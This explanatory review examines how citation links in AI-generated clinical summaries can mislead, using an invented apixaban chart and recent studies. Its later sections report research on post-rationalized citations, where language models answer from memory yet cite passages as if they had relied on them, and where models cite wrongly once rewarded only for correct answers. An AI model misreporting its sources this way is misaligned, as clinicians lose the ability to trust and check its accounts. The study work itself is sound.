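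"Verified" is a poor name for this category because nobody has checked whether the statement agrees with the note. It means only that the note contains a sentence with similar content.

The screen shows only one source sentence, even when the summary sentence draws on several. In the invented chart, sentence 12 mentions the endoscopy and sentence 13 mentions the restart, so a reviewer who sees only one of them can't check all of "Apixaban was restarted after endoscopy". The search also covers only DN-07, so it misses the clinic note in which the GP stops the drug. Participants called a single location intuitive and sufficient, but they couldn't know what it left out.

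The team held 46 remote sessions of about 30 minutes each between November 2023 and January 2024, and published the results in September 2026. Of the 107 clinicians who had expressed interest, 46 took part, and each received a $25 gift card. They worked with two synthetic charts, one for an emergency visit with an ankle injury and one covering several years of outpatient care. They thought aloud as they read and chose how many statements to check.

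Afterwards they filled in the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100. The mean score was high, at 86.25 (95% confidence interval 83.96 to 88.54). When asked how likely they were to recommend the screen, 22 answered 9 or 10 out of 10, and 6 answered 6 or less. Several said they usually have to scroll through a whole note to find where something came from. They also liked that the screen had no permanent citation marks or confidence scores, which they felt would interrupt their reading.

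All of this is evidence that clinicians find the screen pleasant to use. The study had no comparison group and didn't test error detection, so it can't show that the screen is better than ordinary citations to whole documents. Two of the three shareholding authors also founded the company behind the screen, Abstractive Health. The authors disclosed these ties, but they designed the study and analysed the results themselves.

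#### Why similar sentences can disagree

Cosine similarity is a poor guide to the kinds of errors that matter most in medicine:

- **Negation:** "Signs of bleeding on examination" and "No signs of bleeding on examination"
- **Dose:** "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily" and "Apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily"
- **Condition:** "Restart apixaban on 6 March" and "Restart apixaban on 6 March if no bleeding"

The sentences in each pair share a topic and nearly all their words. An embedding compresses a whole sentence into one list of numbers that mostly reflects the sentence's topic, so changing one word or digit usually changes the list only slightly. Training adds to the problem because embedding models are typically trained to distinguish a related sentence from random unrelated ones, which seldom depends on a word like "no".

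A stricter threshold wouldn't solve this. "The patient resumed anticoagulation" is a fair paraphrase of "Apixaban was restarted", but they share no words. The paraphrase could easily score lower than a near-copy with the wrong dose, in which case raising the threshold would reject the correct paraphrase and keep the error.

*From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well similarity separates supported summary sentences from unsupported ones. It scored each summary sentence by its highest cosine similarity to any source sentence. When a supported and an unsupported sentence were paired at random, the supported one had the higher score about 70% of the time for one summarising model and 76% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. Similarity therefore provides some evidence that a statement is supported, but far too little to call the statement "verified".

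#### When there is no source to find

Another weakness of similarity search is that some sentence in the record is always the closest match, even when none supports the statement. In *Think Before You Attribute*, Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2025) asked ChatGPT to summarise a scientific paper, then used software to match the summary's sentences to the paper. Some matches looked wrong, so they searched the paper by hand and found that ChatGPT had made up part of the summary. The software had linked the invented sentences to seemingly random passages.

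Batista and colleagues' system, later named SAFE, adds a step before the matching. A classifier uses 24 features of a sentence, such as its length, its readability and the number of names in it, to predict whether it needs no source, one source or several. If the sentence needs none, the software skips the search. If it needs one, the software looks for the closest passage, and if it needs several, the software also considers pairs of passages. Batista and colleagues tested the system on questions and answers from the web, not on medical records. For a sentence with several sources, they counted the system's result as correct if it included at least two of them and no wrong ones.

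Always choosing the single closest passage gave the right answer for 54.2% of the sentences in the HAGRID dataset, and adding the classifier raised this only to 54.8%. After the researchers corrected labels and removed duplicates by hand, the closest passage was right 70.9% of the time without the classifier and 74.9% with it. The classifier helped much more when the software could also choose pairs of passages, raising accuracy from 38.5% to 76.1%, mainly because it stopped the software from attaching two sources to sentences that needed one.

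Cleaning the data therefore improved simple matching by nearly 17 points, about four times as much as the classifier did. The classifier also doesn't use the source, so it can recognise a sentence that wouldn't normally need a citation, such as a greeting, but can't tell an invented laboratory result from a real one.

#### Using an LLM to do the matching

A developer can also give an LLM the finished statement and the numbered source sentences, and ask which sentences support the statement. The LLM processes the texts together, so it may detect a "no" or an "if" that the embedding does not capture clearly.

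The 2026 edition of ArchEHR-QA tested this task separately. According to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), the dataset grew to 167 cases, 20 for development and 147 for testing, and the competition had four parts. Systems had to restate the patient's question in at most 15 words, pick the smallest set of note sentences that supports an answer, write an answer of at most 75 words, and link each sentence of a clinician-written answer to the note sentences that support it. *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports that only the last part used all 147 test cases, while the others used 47.

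In the linking part of the 2026 edition of ArchEHR-QA, every team gets the same finished answer, so only the links vary. This is useful because a low citation score in the 2025 edition could mean that a system had linked its answer badly or that it had written a different answer. *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* describes the system that took first place in the linking part by prompting LLMs. The paper also reports that MedGemma 3 27B, an open model adapted to medicine, was highly competitive with commercial models when given the right prompt.

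Even a perfect match, though, need not be the sentence that the model relied on.

### Reading links from attention weights

Another method uses **attention weights**, which LLMs already calculate as they write. LLMs write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before the model writes each token, it calculates weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. It does this in successive layers, each with parallel units called heads. Software normally discards the weights afterwards.

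Yan and colleagues turn them into links with a system called ClinTrace:

1. Software splits the source into sentences and notes which tokens belong to each.
2. For every token the model writes, the software averages the attention weights on the source tokens over all layers and heads.
3. It adds up these averages within each source sentence. The sentence with the highest total gets that token's vote.
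4. When the summary sentence is finished, the software links it to every source sentence that received at least a set share of the votes.

In symbols, where ā(i) is the averaged weight on source token i, and τ (tau) is the required share:

```
vote of a token = the source sentence S with the largest sum of ā(i) over all i in S
link to S if (votes for S) / (tokens in the summary sentence) ≥ τ
```

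Suppose "Apixaban was restarted after endoscopy" has ten tokens. Seven are matched to DN-07:s13, two to DN-07:s12 and one to an unrelated sentence. If τ is 0.2, the software links the statement to sentences 13 and 12, which together cover the drug and the endoscopy. Raising τ to 0.3 drops sentence 12. The sums also favor long sentences, because they have more tokens whose weights are added.

The team tested this on 1,662 online consultations between doctors and patients, 257 of which included a photograph, and on 1,603 chest X-ray reports. The summaries came from two fairly small models, the general-purpose Qwen3-8B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which has extra medical training. The links had F1 scores of 92.2% for Qwen3 and 97.2% for HuatuoGPT on the X-ray reports, and 88.5% and 94.1% on the text-only consultations.

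Those are excellent scores, but the comparison with other methods is less convincing. When the researchers asked Qwen3 to name its own sources, it scored 28.5% on the X-ray reports, compared with 27.3% for random links. In MAPLE, a Qwen3 model of the same size reached 86.9% when it cited as it wrote. The tasks and scoring differ, but such a large gap suggests that a better prompt might have raised Qwen3's score on the X-ray reports.

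The similarity baseline was probably weak too. For the links, the team used the summarising model's own embeddings and those of CLIP, a model built to match pictures with captions. They used a sentence-embedding model to look for unsupported statements, but left it out of the comparison of links. The study therefore doesn't show that attention works better than the kind of matching used in the click-to-inspect screen.

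Another LLM, Claude Opus 4.6, labeled which source sentences were correct. The researchers checked 100 of its labels by hand and acknowledge that the model may be unreliable on negation and subtle clinical reasoning.

The weights can also show when a statement has no clear source. If a token's attention is spread thinly over the record, no sentence gets a high total, and the software can give the statement a low "groundedness" score. Withholding the lowest-scoring fifth of HuatuoGPT's output raised the share of fully supported text from 61.7% to 72.6%, but withholding text helped very little for Qwen3.

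The main problem is that attention can identify the right source sentence even when the model misreports it. Only 63% of the HuatuoGPT statements with correct links were fully supported by the source. A model can attend closely to "if no bleeding" and still leave it out. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that high attention also doesn't prove that a sentence caused the statement. The software also needs access to the model's internals, which commercial services generally don't give their customers.

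### Copying instead of rewriting

A system can show the reader only source sentences, which leaves no paraphrase to check. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on clinical guidelines rather than patient records. In its most successful method, the model first chooses the guideline that fits the question. It then receives that guideline with numbered lines and returns the numbers of the smallest set of lines that answers the question. Software fetches and displays those lines. Because the model writes none of the displayed text, it can't change a dose or drop a "not" from within a line.

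They compared using line numbers with telling the model to copy the relevant sentences word for word. The main test used gpt-oss-120b on 96 questions about acute care at University College London Hospitals. With line numbers, the answers contained 94% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 83% for direct copying. But only 54% of the words they displayed were in the reference answers, down from 79%, and the average answer grew from 45 words to 109.

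Three clinicians from the research team then compared the line-number answers with the guidelines. They rated 62.5% as just right, 29% as containing too much, and 8% as having a minor omission. None had a major omission, although four of the 96 answers were irrelevant to the question.

Under a different prompt, the model had to copy the smallest safe set of sentences and label the safety-critical ones. Its answers were as short as those from direct copying but less safe, with major omissions in 16.7% of them. The answer to one question about pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, left out the follow-up with a cardiologist and the medicine that protects the stomach during treatment.

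The main test favors the line-number method in two ways. The researchers built the reference answers by selecting lines from the guidelines, which is what the method does, and those guidelines are about a quarter as long as the ones for a second set of 50 questions, from Somerset. Clinicians wrote the Somerset answers in their own words, and the method recovered only 57% of those words. Some of that drop reflects the different wording.

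The selected text can also be too long. On full national guidelines of about 5,000 words, GPT-5-mini returned an average of 441 words for questions whose reference answers averaged 28, which might save a reader little time over searching the guideline. For documents this long, another method usually found more of the relevant content in fewer words. One model drafted an answer from memory, and a second picked guideline sentences to support or correct the draft. The reader again saw only copied text.

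Ive and colleagues compared ways of extracting text and found which works best. They didn't compare extraction with an ordinary AI summary, which is written in the model's own words, so their results don't show how many errors extraction prevents or how much harder the extracted text is to read.

Exact copying also doesn't prevent misleading selections. The units in this study were lines, which averaged about ten words in the London guidelines, so a selected line can omit a condition that appears on the next line. In a patient's chart, a later note can also overrule an earlier one. If the system returned only sentence 13 of DN-07, the reader would see the exact instruction to restart apixaban, with no sign that the GP had stopped the drug three days after the restart date.

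## What does a link prove, and what does it leave open?

A working link proves that a passage exists and shows the reader where it is. Readers can easily assume more, for instance that the statement beside the link is correct and up to date. The table separates five propositions that are easy to confuse. Each example comes from the invented apixaban chart and fails the proposition in its row but satisfies every proposition above it.

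| Proposition | What a reviewer has to look at | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The link resolves to the intended text | The identifier, the version and the stored quotation | Someone edits the note, and s13 now opens the sentence about pausing the drug |
| That text supports the claim | The linked sentences and their context | "Apixaban was restarted after endoscopy [DN-07:s13]" |
| Nothing else in the record contradicts or supersedes the claim | The rest of the record | "The plan is to restart apixaban on 6 March if there is no bleeding [DN-07:s13]." The GP has since stopped the drug. |
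| The summary includes what matters | The record, and what the reader needs it for | A summary that consists only of "Apixaban was held on 2 March for endoscopy [DN-07:s12]" |
| The record is true | The patient, the pharmacy or other evidence outside the record | A complete and correctly linked summary of CN-09, which the GP typed into the wrong patient's chart |

Software can check on its own whether a link resolves. The link also makes it much easier for a reader to judge whether the source supports the summary, because it opens the record at the right sentence. It doesn't help check the other three propositions, which depend on text the link doesn't point to or on facts outside the record.

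A claim can also fail an early test and pass a later one, because it can be true even if none of the cited sentences establishes it. Chu and colleagues therefore score a summary's content separately from its citations.

### The apixaban sentence

The link in "Apixaban was restarted after endoscopy [DN-07:s13]" passes the easiest test because it opens version 1 of the discharge note at the sentence "Restart apixaban 5 mg twice daily on 6 March if no bleeding."

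That sentence doesn't support the claim, because it is a conditional instruction and the summary reports it as an event. The patient may have bled on 5 March, or may never have restarted the tablets. Adding a link to sentence 12 wouldn't help, because that sentence only explains why the hospital paused the drug. Neither sentence confirms that the endoscopy took place.

Kazemzadeh and colleagues list this problem as future work for their summariser. They want it to distinguish drugs a doctor has ordered from drugs the patient has received, reported taking or stopped, and to show uncertainty when the record doesn't show which applies.

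The claim that the patient restarted apixaban may still be true. According to the clinic note, the GP stopped apixaban on 9 March, and a drug that a doctor stops is usually one the patient is taking. The patient had probably restarted it, then, although the GP could also have cancelled a prescription that the patient never resumed. The best evidence for the restart is in a note that the summary doesn't cite. A reviewer who deleted the claim as false would also be making a mistake.

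The clinic note doesn't contradict the statement, since a patient can restart apixaban on 6 March and stop it on 9 March. But most readers would conclude from the statement that the patient still takes the blood thinner, and the note shows that this is no longer true. A doctor who relied on the summary would wrongly assume that apixaban was protecting the patient from clots, and wouldn't learn about the black stools, a possible sign of bleeding.

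The chart can't show whether the patient swallowed any tablets between 6 and 9 March. It also can't show whether the black stools came from bleeding, because iron tablets can turn stools black too. Someone would have to ask the patient, check what the pharmacy dispensed and order a blood test.

A better summary would be:

> "The hospital planned to restart apixaban on 6 March if there was no bleeding [DN-07:s13]. The patient has had black stools since 8 March, and the GP stopped apixaban on 9 March [CN-09:s4]. Neither note records whether the patient had restarted it."

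This is several times as long as the original. Its last sentence has no link, because no sentence in either note could support it.

### What rewriting does to a claim

Real summaries contain the same confusion between plans and events. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), emergency-medicine residents compared AI summaries of 100 visits with the doctors' original notes. In one case, a doctor ordered acetaminophen (paracetamol) but the patient never received it, and GPT-4 misreported the treatment.

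Rewriting can also confuse the order of events. Two of the GPT-4 summaries presented an interim plan as the final one. One gave the plan that a doctor had handed over at the end of a shift, which was to follow up on laboratory results and advice from psychiatry. The final plan was that the patient was safe to go home. A link to the handover sentence would have looked convincing because the words matched. To notice the error, the reader would have needed to know that a later sentence in the same note replaced that plan.

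A summary sentence often combines several source sentences. For example, "The hospital paused apixaban for an endoscopy, and the GP later stopped it" needs links to both DN-07:s12 and CN-09:s4. If both links come at the end of the sentence, the reader has to work out which one supports which claim. Putting each link directly after the claim it supports would be clearer.

Causal claims are harder to judge. CN-09:s4 joins the black stools and the GP's decision with a semicolon. A model could easily write that the GP stopped apixaban *because of* the black stools. That is probably right, and most doctors would read the note that way, but the reason is an inference, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the sentence supports it. The sentence clearly doesn't support "apixaban caused bleeding", which adds a diagnosis and a cause. In the emergency-department study, GPT-4 attributed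 one patient's headache to changes after surgery, an explanation that the doctor's note did not contain.

A developer can forbid causal language. *TRACER* (Durante, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns intensive care video and medication records into hourly reports. Its instructions allow only statements about timing, such as that a patient moved while a sedative was running. The researchers audited ten reports and found no invented causal language. The restriction makes claims easier to check but leaves more of the interpretation to the reader.

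Rewriting also tends to remove uncertainty. "Rule out pneumonia" means a doctor is checking for pneumonia, so a summary that lists pneumonia as a diagnosis keeps the key word but changes the meaning. People make this mistake too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations and found what they call "hardened uncertainty". In one case, a doctor told a patient "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise), and the note recorded a definite diagnosis. An AI summary could be faithful to that note and still express more confidence than the doctor had.

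### Later notes and corrections

The reviewer has to search beyond the linked passage to find out whether anything supersedes a claim, and a similarity search may return outdated text. For example, a diagnosis that a doctor has withdrawn still closely matches a question about that diagnosis (Nakajima, 2026, *MedBeads*).

Nakajima's proposed system adds each correction as a new entry that points back to the one it amends or retracts, and it never overwrites an entry. Software can then identify the current entry and give it to the model.

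This works for formal corrections, but the GP in the invented chart didn't correct the discharge note. The hospital's plan was reasonable when it was written, and the GP recorded what happened next. CN-09 has no link back to DN-07. To connect them, the software would need another rule, such as one that groups all entries about the same drug. *MedBeads* includes similar rules, but Nakajima has tried the system only on 1,135 synthetic patients and has not tested whether it reduces errors in summaries.

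Trusting the newest document is not always enough, because a document's date can differ from the date of the events in it. *Generated Context versus Governed State* (Pissarra and Souza, 2026) proposes that systems store four times for each piece of evidence: when the event happened, when someone documented it, when the system received it, and when the system began to take it into account. The paper reports no experiments, and both authors work for a company that builds such systems, but the distinction is useful. Suppose the hospital didn't finish DN-07 until 20 March. Software that sorted by document date would place the plan to restart apixaban after the GP's decision to stop it. In the Australian warfarin case, the discharge summary did come six weeks late.

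### Statements that something is absent

A summary can state an absence, such as "the patient has had no bleeding", for two different reasons. A doctor may have examined the patient and written "No signs of bleeding", in which case the summary can link to that sentence like any other. Or the model may have found no mention of bleeding, so there is no sentence to link to. Pissarra and Souza describe this as the difference between evidence of absence and absence of evidence.

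*Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) prompts a model to compare claims in clinical notes with the structured tables in the same record, and to distinguish claims the tables contradict from claims they don't cover. If a table contradicts a claim, the model must give the row number. If the tables contain nothing relevant, it must leave that field blank.

The *TRACER* audit shows how often claims that something was absent can be wrong, even when the rest of a report is reliable. Durante and colleagues took five hourly reports from each of two patients' stays and extracted 153 checkable claims. They compared each claim with the medication record and minute-by-minute video descriptions produced by another run of the software.

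| Result | Claims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 129 (84.3%) |
| Cited minutes only partly matched the activity | 12 |
| Misleading description of overall movement | 3 |
| False statement that an action did not occur | 3 |
| False statement that no medication was given | 3 |
| The same medication error, repeated in a later part of the report | 3 |

Whenever a report named a drug, the drug, dose, route and minute were all correct. But three of the ten reports stated that the patient had received no medication during an hour when the record showed some, and each repeated the error in the part that compares medication with movement. False statements of absence made up 9 of the 24 errors. The sample is small, and the reports came from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which the team chose partly for its low cost. However, another model uses these reports to answer clinicians' questions, so a false "none" can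 reappear in its answers.

The medication errors were avoidable because the medication record is a list of timed entries. Ordinary software can count the entries for each hour and block the word "none" if the count is above zero. Free text is harder to check because a note can describe bleeding without using the word "bleeding".

For free text, the best support for an absence is a record of the search. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether the condition for restarting apixaban was met, and the summary states that the chart contains no record of bleeding from 2 to 6 March. Instead of a link to a sentence, the software could attach this:

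| Part of the search record | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Any sign of bleeding from 2 to 6 March |
| Files searched | All notes and laboratory results from those days, and later notes that refer to them, with version numbers |
| What the search looked for | Bleeding, haemorrhage, black stools, vomiting blood, a fall in haemoglobin |
| Files it could not read | One scanned letter |
| Time of the search | 10 March, 09:14 |
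| Result | No matches |

This supports "the search found no record of bleeding in these files" but not "the patient did not bleed". The patient may have bled at home and told nobody, or the unread letter might mention bleeding.

Nakajima makes a similar proposal for everything a model receives. The system should return every relevant entry within stated limits and list anything it left out because of access rules or lack of space. The result is complete only relative to those limits. *TRACER* already applies part of this idea to video. Its instructions give "no movement detected min 0-18" as an acceptable statement, so the reader knows which minutes to check. If the picture is too poor to judge, the software must label an action unidentifiable rather than absent.

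### What the summary leaves out

Durante and colleagues point out that their audit could not detect omissions, because it started from the claims in the reports. Checking every link in a summary has the same limitation.

Williams and colleagues did check for omissions in their emergency-department study. They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now outdated, but the comparison between them is still informative. Each summary covered a single doctor's note, typically about 800 words long. Two residents reviewed every summary and settled their disagreements, with a senior doctor's help where necessary.

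| Share of summaries with at least one | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| Hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| Omission of relevant information | 50% | 47% |

GPT-4 was much more accurate than its predecessor but left out relevant information almost as often. It most often omitted findings from the physical examination, such as a heart murmur or a cut. The hallucination figure probably overstates how often GPT-4 would hallucinate in ordinary use. The notes had passages blacked out to protect patients' privacy, and the largest group of GPT-4's hallucinations, 15 of them, came from filling in those gaps.

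Most of the errors had little potential for harm, and the average score was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7. A senior doctor judged that three could cause permanent harm. In one, the summary filled a gap by reporting vertigo, probably from a stroke, instead of a migraine. The other two were omissions. One summary didn't mention that the hospital had activated its emergency stroke response, and another left out the measured pressure in a patient's eye.

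Newer models still omit information. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays, and their software suggested ten possible omissions in each summary. Two clinicians reviewed the suggestions independently, and in 24 of the 25 summaries both confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission. This result isn't directly comparable with the 47% from the earlier study, because a hospital stay has far more text than one emergency note and the software had pointed the clinicians to likely gaps. The clinicians also saw no decoys, so it is hard to tell how readily they would have accepted a poor suggestion.

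The two clinicians often disagreed about what matters. At least one accepted 141 of the 250 suggestions, but both accepted only 71. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label omissions, and its results depend even more on how an omission is defined. In one collection of hospital records, GPT-5 classed 61% of source sentences as important and missing from the summary. The summaries were about a tenth as long as the records, so they could hardly have included everything in those sentences, even allowing for repetition. An omission rate means little unless the researchers explain what they expected the summary to contain.

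A summary can omit information because the model never received the relevant note, or because it received the note and left the information out. The tool that Kahl and colleagues tested could handle only 8,192 tokens, and one physician complained that this had limited a summary to two notes. In another case, the tool had received a note about a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant but didn't mention the assessment in the summary. A list of the files that the model received would reveal the missing notes but not the missing assessment, because the model had that file.

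#### A second check

Defenders of links can fairly reply that nobody designed them to show completeness. A footnote in a history book shows where a statement comes from, and no reader expects it to prove that the author left nothing out. The reply is correct, but it means that a hospital which wants to catch omissions needs a separate check that starts from the record:

1. Software goes through the source sentences and selects those that the reader is likely to need.
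2. For each of them, it checks whether the summary contains the same information.
3. It shows the reviewer the important sentences that the summary lacks, with their identifiers.
4. The reviewer decides whether to add them.

In the invented chart, this should bring up CN-09:s4, a sentence that mentions possible bleeding and a stopped blood thinner. The original summary mentions neither.

The difficult step is selecting which sentences from the record to check against the summary. Lin and colleagues trained a model on thousands of past summaries written by doctors to predict which sentences a doctor would include. An LLM then compares only the 100 highest-ranked sentences with the summary. The whole check takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents. For the same 25 summaries, it found an average of 5.6 omissions that at least one clinician confirmed, compared with 3.3 when an LLM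 selected the sentences. But a model trained this way may also learn to give a low rank to information that doctors habitually leave out. The study doesn't show how many omissions the software missed, because nobody read the full records to count them.

For some topics, a fixed list of required contents may be safer. Chu and colleagues define the minimum that each kind of summary in their collection should contain. A summary of side effects, for instance, has to name the side effect and give its frequency. A hospital could require summaries about blood thinners to give the current status, the dose, the last change and the reason for it, a standard the apixaban summary would fail.

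Asking an LLM whether anything is missing works poorly. Fox and colleagues took notes from medical consultations and removed one fact from each, or added or altered one. They had an LLM judge the notes against the transcripts, using eight methods. The judges scored notes with added or altered content below a complete version of the same note 79% to 94% of the time. They did so for notes with a missing fact only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. The researchers suggest that omissions are harder to detect because they give the model no text to examine.

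The results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of the complete ones. A more sensitive version flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively, but still missed nearly two thirds of the incomplete notes. Both versions had particular trouble when a fact missing from one section of the note appeared under another heading.

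A more thorough check gives the reviewer more to read. Bedi and colleagues adjusted their software so that, on average, no more than 15% of the omissions in a document would stay hidden. To meet that limit in two collections of hospital records, the software had to show reviewers 62% and 66% of all source sentences, which is close to having them read the whole chart.

In a test of the software, three clinicians completed 75 reviews. Without it, they found 50.4% of the omissions that GPT-5 had labelled. With it, either they or the software pointed out 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. The share the clinicians found themselves rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. In an automated comparison of the edited summaries, omissions fell by similar amounts with and without the software. The software brought more omissions to the clinicians' attention, but the study gives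 no good evidence that it made the final summaries more complete.

### Errors already in the record

A summary can pass every check against the record and still be wrong about the patient, because the record itself can be wrong. Some of the errors in records now come from other AI tools. *One note in three* (2026), a companion to the study by Fox and colleagues, examined three commercial AI scribes, which draft a doctor's note from a recorded consultation. The scribes produced 565 notes from 142 consultations, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one verified failure. The largest group of failures concerned allergies and medication.

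Two of the three scribes also described physical examinations in notes from telephone consultations. They presented what the patient said as the doctor's own observations. If a doctor signs such a note, it becomes a source record, and a later summary can cite the invented examination with a valid link.

Notes written by people also differ from the conversation. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The collection with more errors averaged 10.7 discrepancies per note, and over half of all discrepancies were missing facts. Doctors normally apply a less strict standard, since a good note can be brief. But because notes can leave out facts, "the notes do not mention bleeding" is weak evidence that nobody mentioned bleeding.

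*TRACER* has a similar weakness. The audit checked the hourly reports against minute-by-minute descriptions a model had produced from the video. On a separate set of test clips, that model detected only 53.3% of the actions that human annotators had marked. A report of "no movement" could therefore match its source even though the patient was moving.

Comparing different parts of the record can expose some errors. If a clinic note lists apixaban as a current drug and the medication table shows that the GP stopped it, at least one of them is wrong or out of date. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* describes software that can flag such conflicts for a reviewer, but someone still has to find out which entry is right. If a clinician copied a mistake from the medication table into the note, the two entries agree and the comparison misses it.

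## Did the model use the source it cites?

A source can support a statement without being the reason the model wrote it. In the invented discharge note, sentence 13 gives the dose of apixaban as 5 mg twice daily, which is also the standard dose for many patients. A model could write "5 mg twice daily" from what it learned in training and then link the statement to DN-07:s13. The link would be correct, but a reader couldn't tell from the screen that the model hadn't relied on the note. A model can also rely on a source that doesn't support what it writes. "Apixaban was restarted after endoscopy" very likely came from sentence 13, which doesn't support it.

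Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, set three conditions for a faithful citation:

1. The cited document is one of those the model received.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

The third condition separates **citation faithfulness** from support. A model fails it through **post-rationalization** if it answers from memory and then looks for a document that seems to fit. Asked for the capital of Germany, it might produce "Berlin" from memory and then cite a document that confirms it. A model that had read the answer in that document would produce the same output.

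### The planting test

Because the output can look the same either way, Wallat and colleagues tested how easily they could move a citation. Their reasoning was that irrelevant text added to a document shouldn't change what the model cites, as long as the answer stays the same. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from several passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for those words.
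3. The same model answers the question again.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes a model that correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there.

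The original test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, and questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The results depended heavily on which passage the researchers planted the words in. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and in 12% when it was a random passage. The paper's headline figure, "up to 57%", is therefore the highest of three results for one 2024 model.

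### A version with a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model with 7 billion parameters. It received five passages per question and had to end each sentence with exactly one citation. For each cited sentence, the researchers planted the four consecutive words with the most letters. They also asked how often the model would have cited the altered passage with nothing planted in it, and subtracted that rate:

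```
attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted)
                  − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)
```

In the main variant, the words are added to a passage that the model received but didn't cite for that sentence. Removing them restores the original input exactly. Because the model always chose the most probable next token, it then gives its original answer, which by definition didn't cite that passage for that sentence. The control rate is therefore zero, and the attributable rate equals the raw rate. For Natural Questions, the attributable rate is 52/371 − 0/371 = 14.0%.

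The table gives the attributable rates for this variant. The base model is Qwen2.5 without further training, and the other three are search agents that other teams trained from it.

| Questions | Base model (95% interval) | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (10.4–17.8) | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (6.2–12.0) | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (11.8–18.2) | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
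| RAGTruth | 2.9% (1.8–3.9) | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the base model's rate on Wikipedia-based questions as roughly one citation in seven. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but for QAMPARI, which also uses Wikipedia, the rate is one in eleven. RAGTruth uses web pages and has longer answers, and the researchers can't tell which of these differences explains its low rate.

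The control is zero in this variant, so it doesn't explain why these rates are so far below 57%. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Wallat and colleagues counted only the 63% to 70% of answers that repeated the original statement, whereas Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. Treating the other answers as unmoved would lower the 57% to no more than about 40%. The prompt may matter too. Command R+ first wrote an answer without citations and then a version with them, which could encourage it to choose citations by matching words.

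#### A rate of 79–90% that meant nothing

The control matters most when the researchers add the words to a passage that the model has already cited for a different sentence. Suppose the first sentence of an answer cites passage 1 and the second cites passage 2. The researchers copy words from the first sentence into passage 2, run the model again and check whether passage 2 appears anywhere among the citations. It does in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, which would look like widespread post-rationalization without the control.

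But the researchers chose passage 2 because the original answer already cited it, so the control rate is 100%. Planting the words made citations of that passage 10 to 21 percentage points less common. A stricter count, limited to cases where the sentence that supplied the words now cites the passage, gives attributable rates of 11% to 20%. Only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate, and its rate was 10.6%.

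#### Training on correct answers

The developers of the three search agents had trained them with rewards for correct final answers, but Khan and Bhuyan found no detectable gain in how well the agents cited those answers. Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from the base model by amounts that could easily be chance. R-Search had a higher rate than the base model on all four datasets, and the increase of 3.0 points on RAGTruth was statistically significant.

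The reward may explain this, because an agent loses nothing by citing the wrong passage if its answer is right. The study was large enough to detect a change of about 7 points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. The researchers turned off the agents' own searches to give every model the same passages, and the agents might cite differently when they search for themselves.

### What the test can't show

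A citation that moves shows that a few matching words can redirect it, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. In the Batman example, the model may have read the answer in the Ledger article both times and simply attached the wrong number the second time. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the new citation could also be reasonable, since the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and after the planting the altered passage did contain some of the answer's words. They did not check a sample of cases by hand to see how often this applied. The test can also miss post-rationalization, because a model that answers from memory and then carefully picks the best passage would pass.

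*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests more directly where an answer came from. The researchers changed a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages and asked the question again. The model should give the false date if it relies on the passages and the true date if it relies on memory. In one case, they changed the year in the passages about the Seljuk Empire to 1866. The model still gave the correct year, 1037, and cited two of the altered passages.

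Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable answers came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers still had a citation. The rates depend on how implausible the false date is, since a model may be right to reject an absurd one. With dates only two to five years off, the rates were 4.6% and 8.5% for the two models tested. An early version of the experiment left the true date in some passage titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

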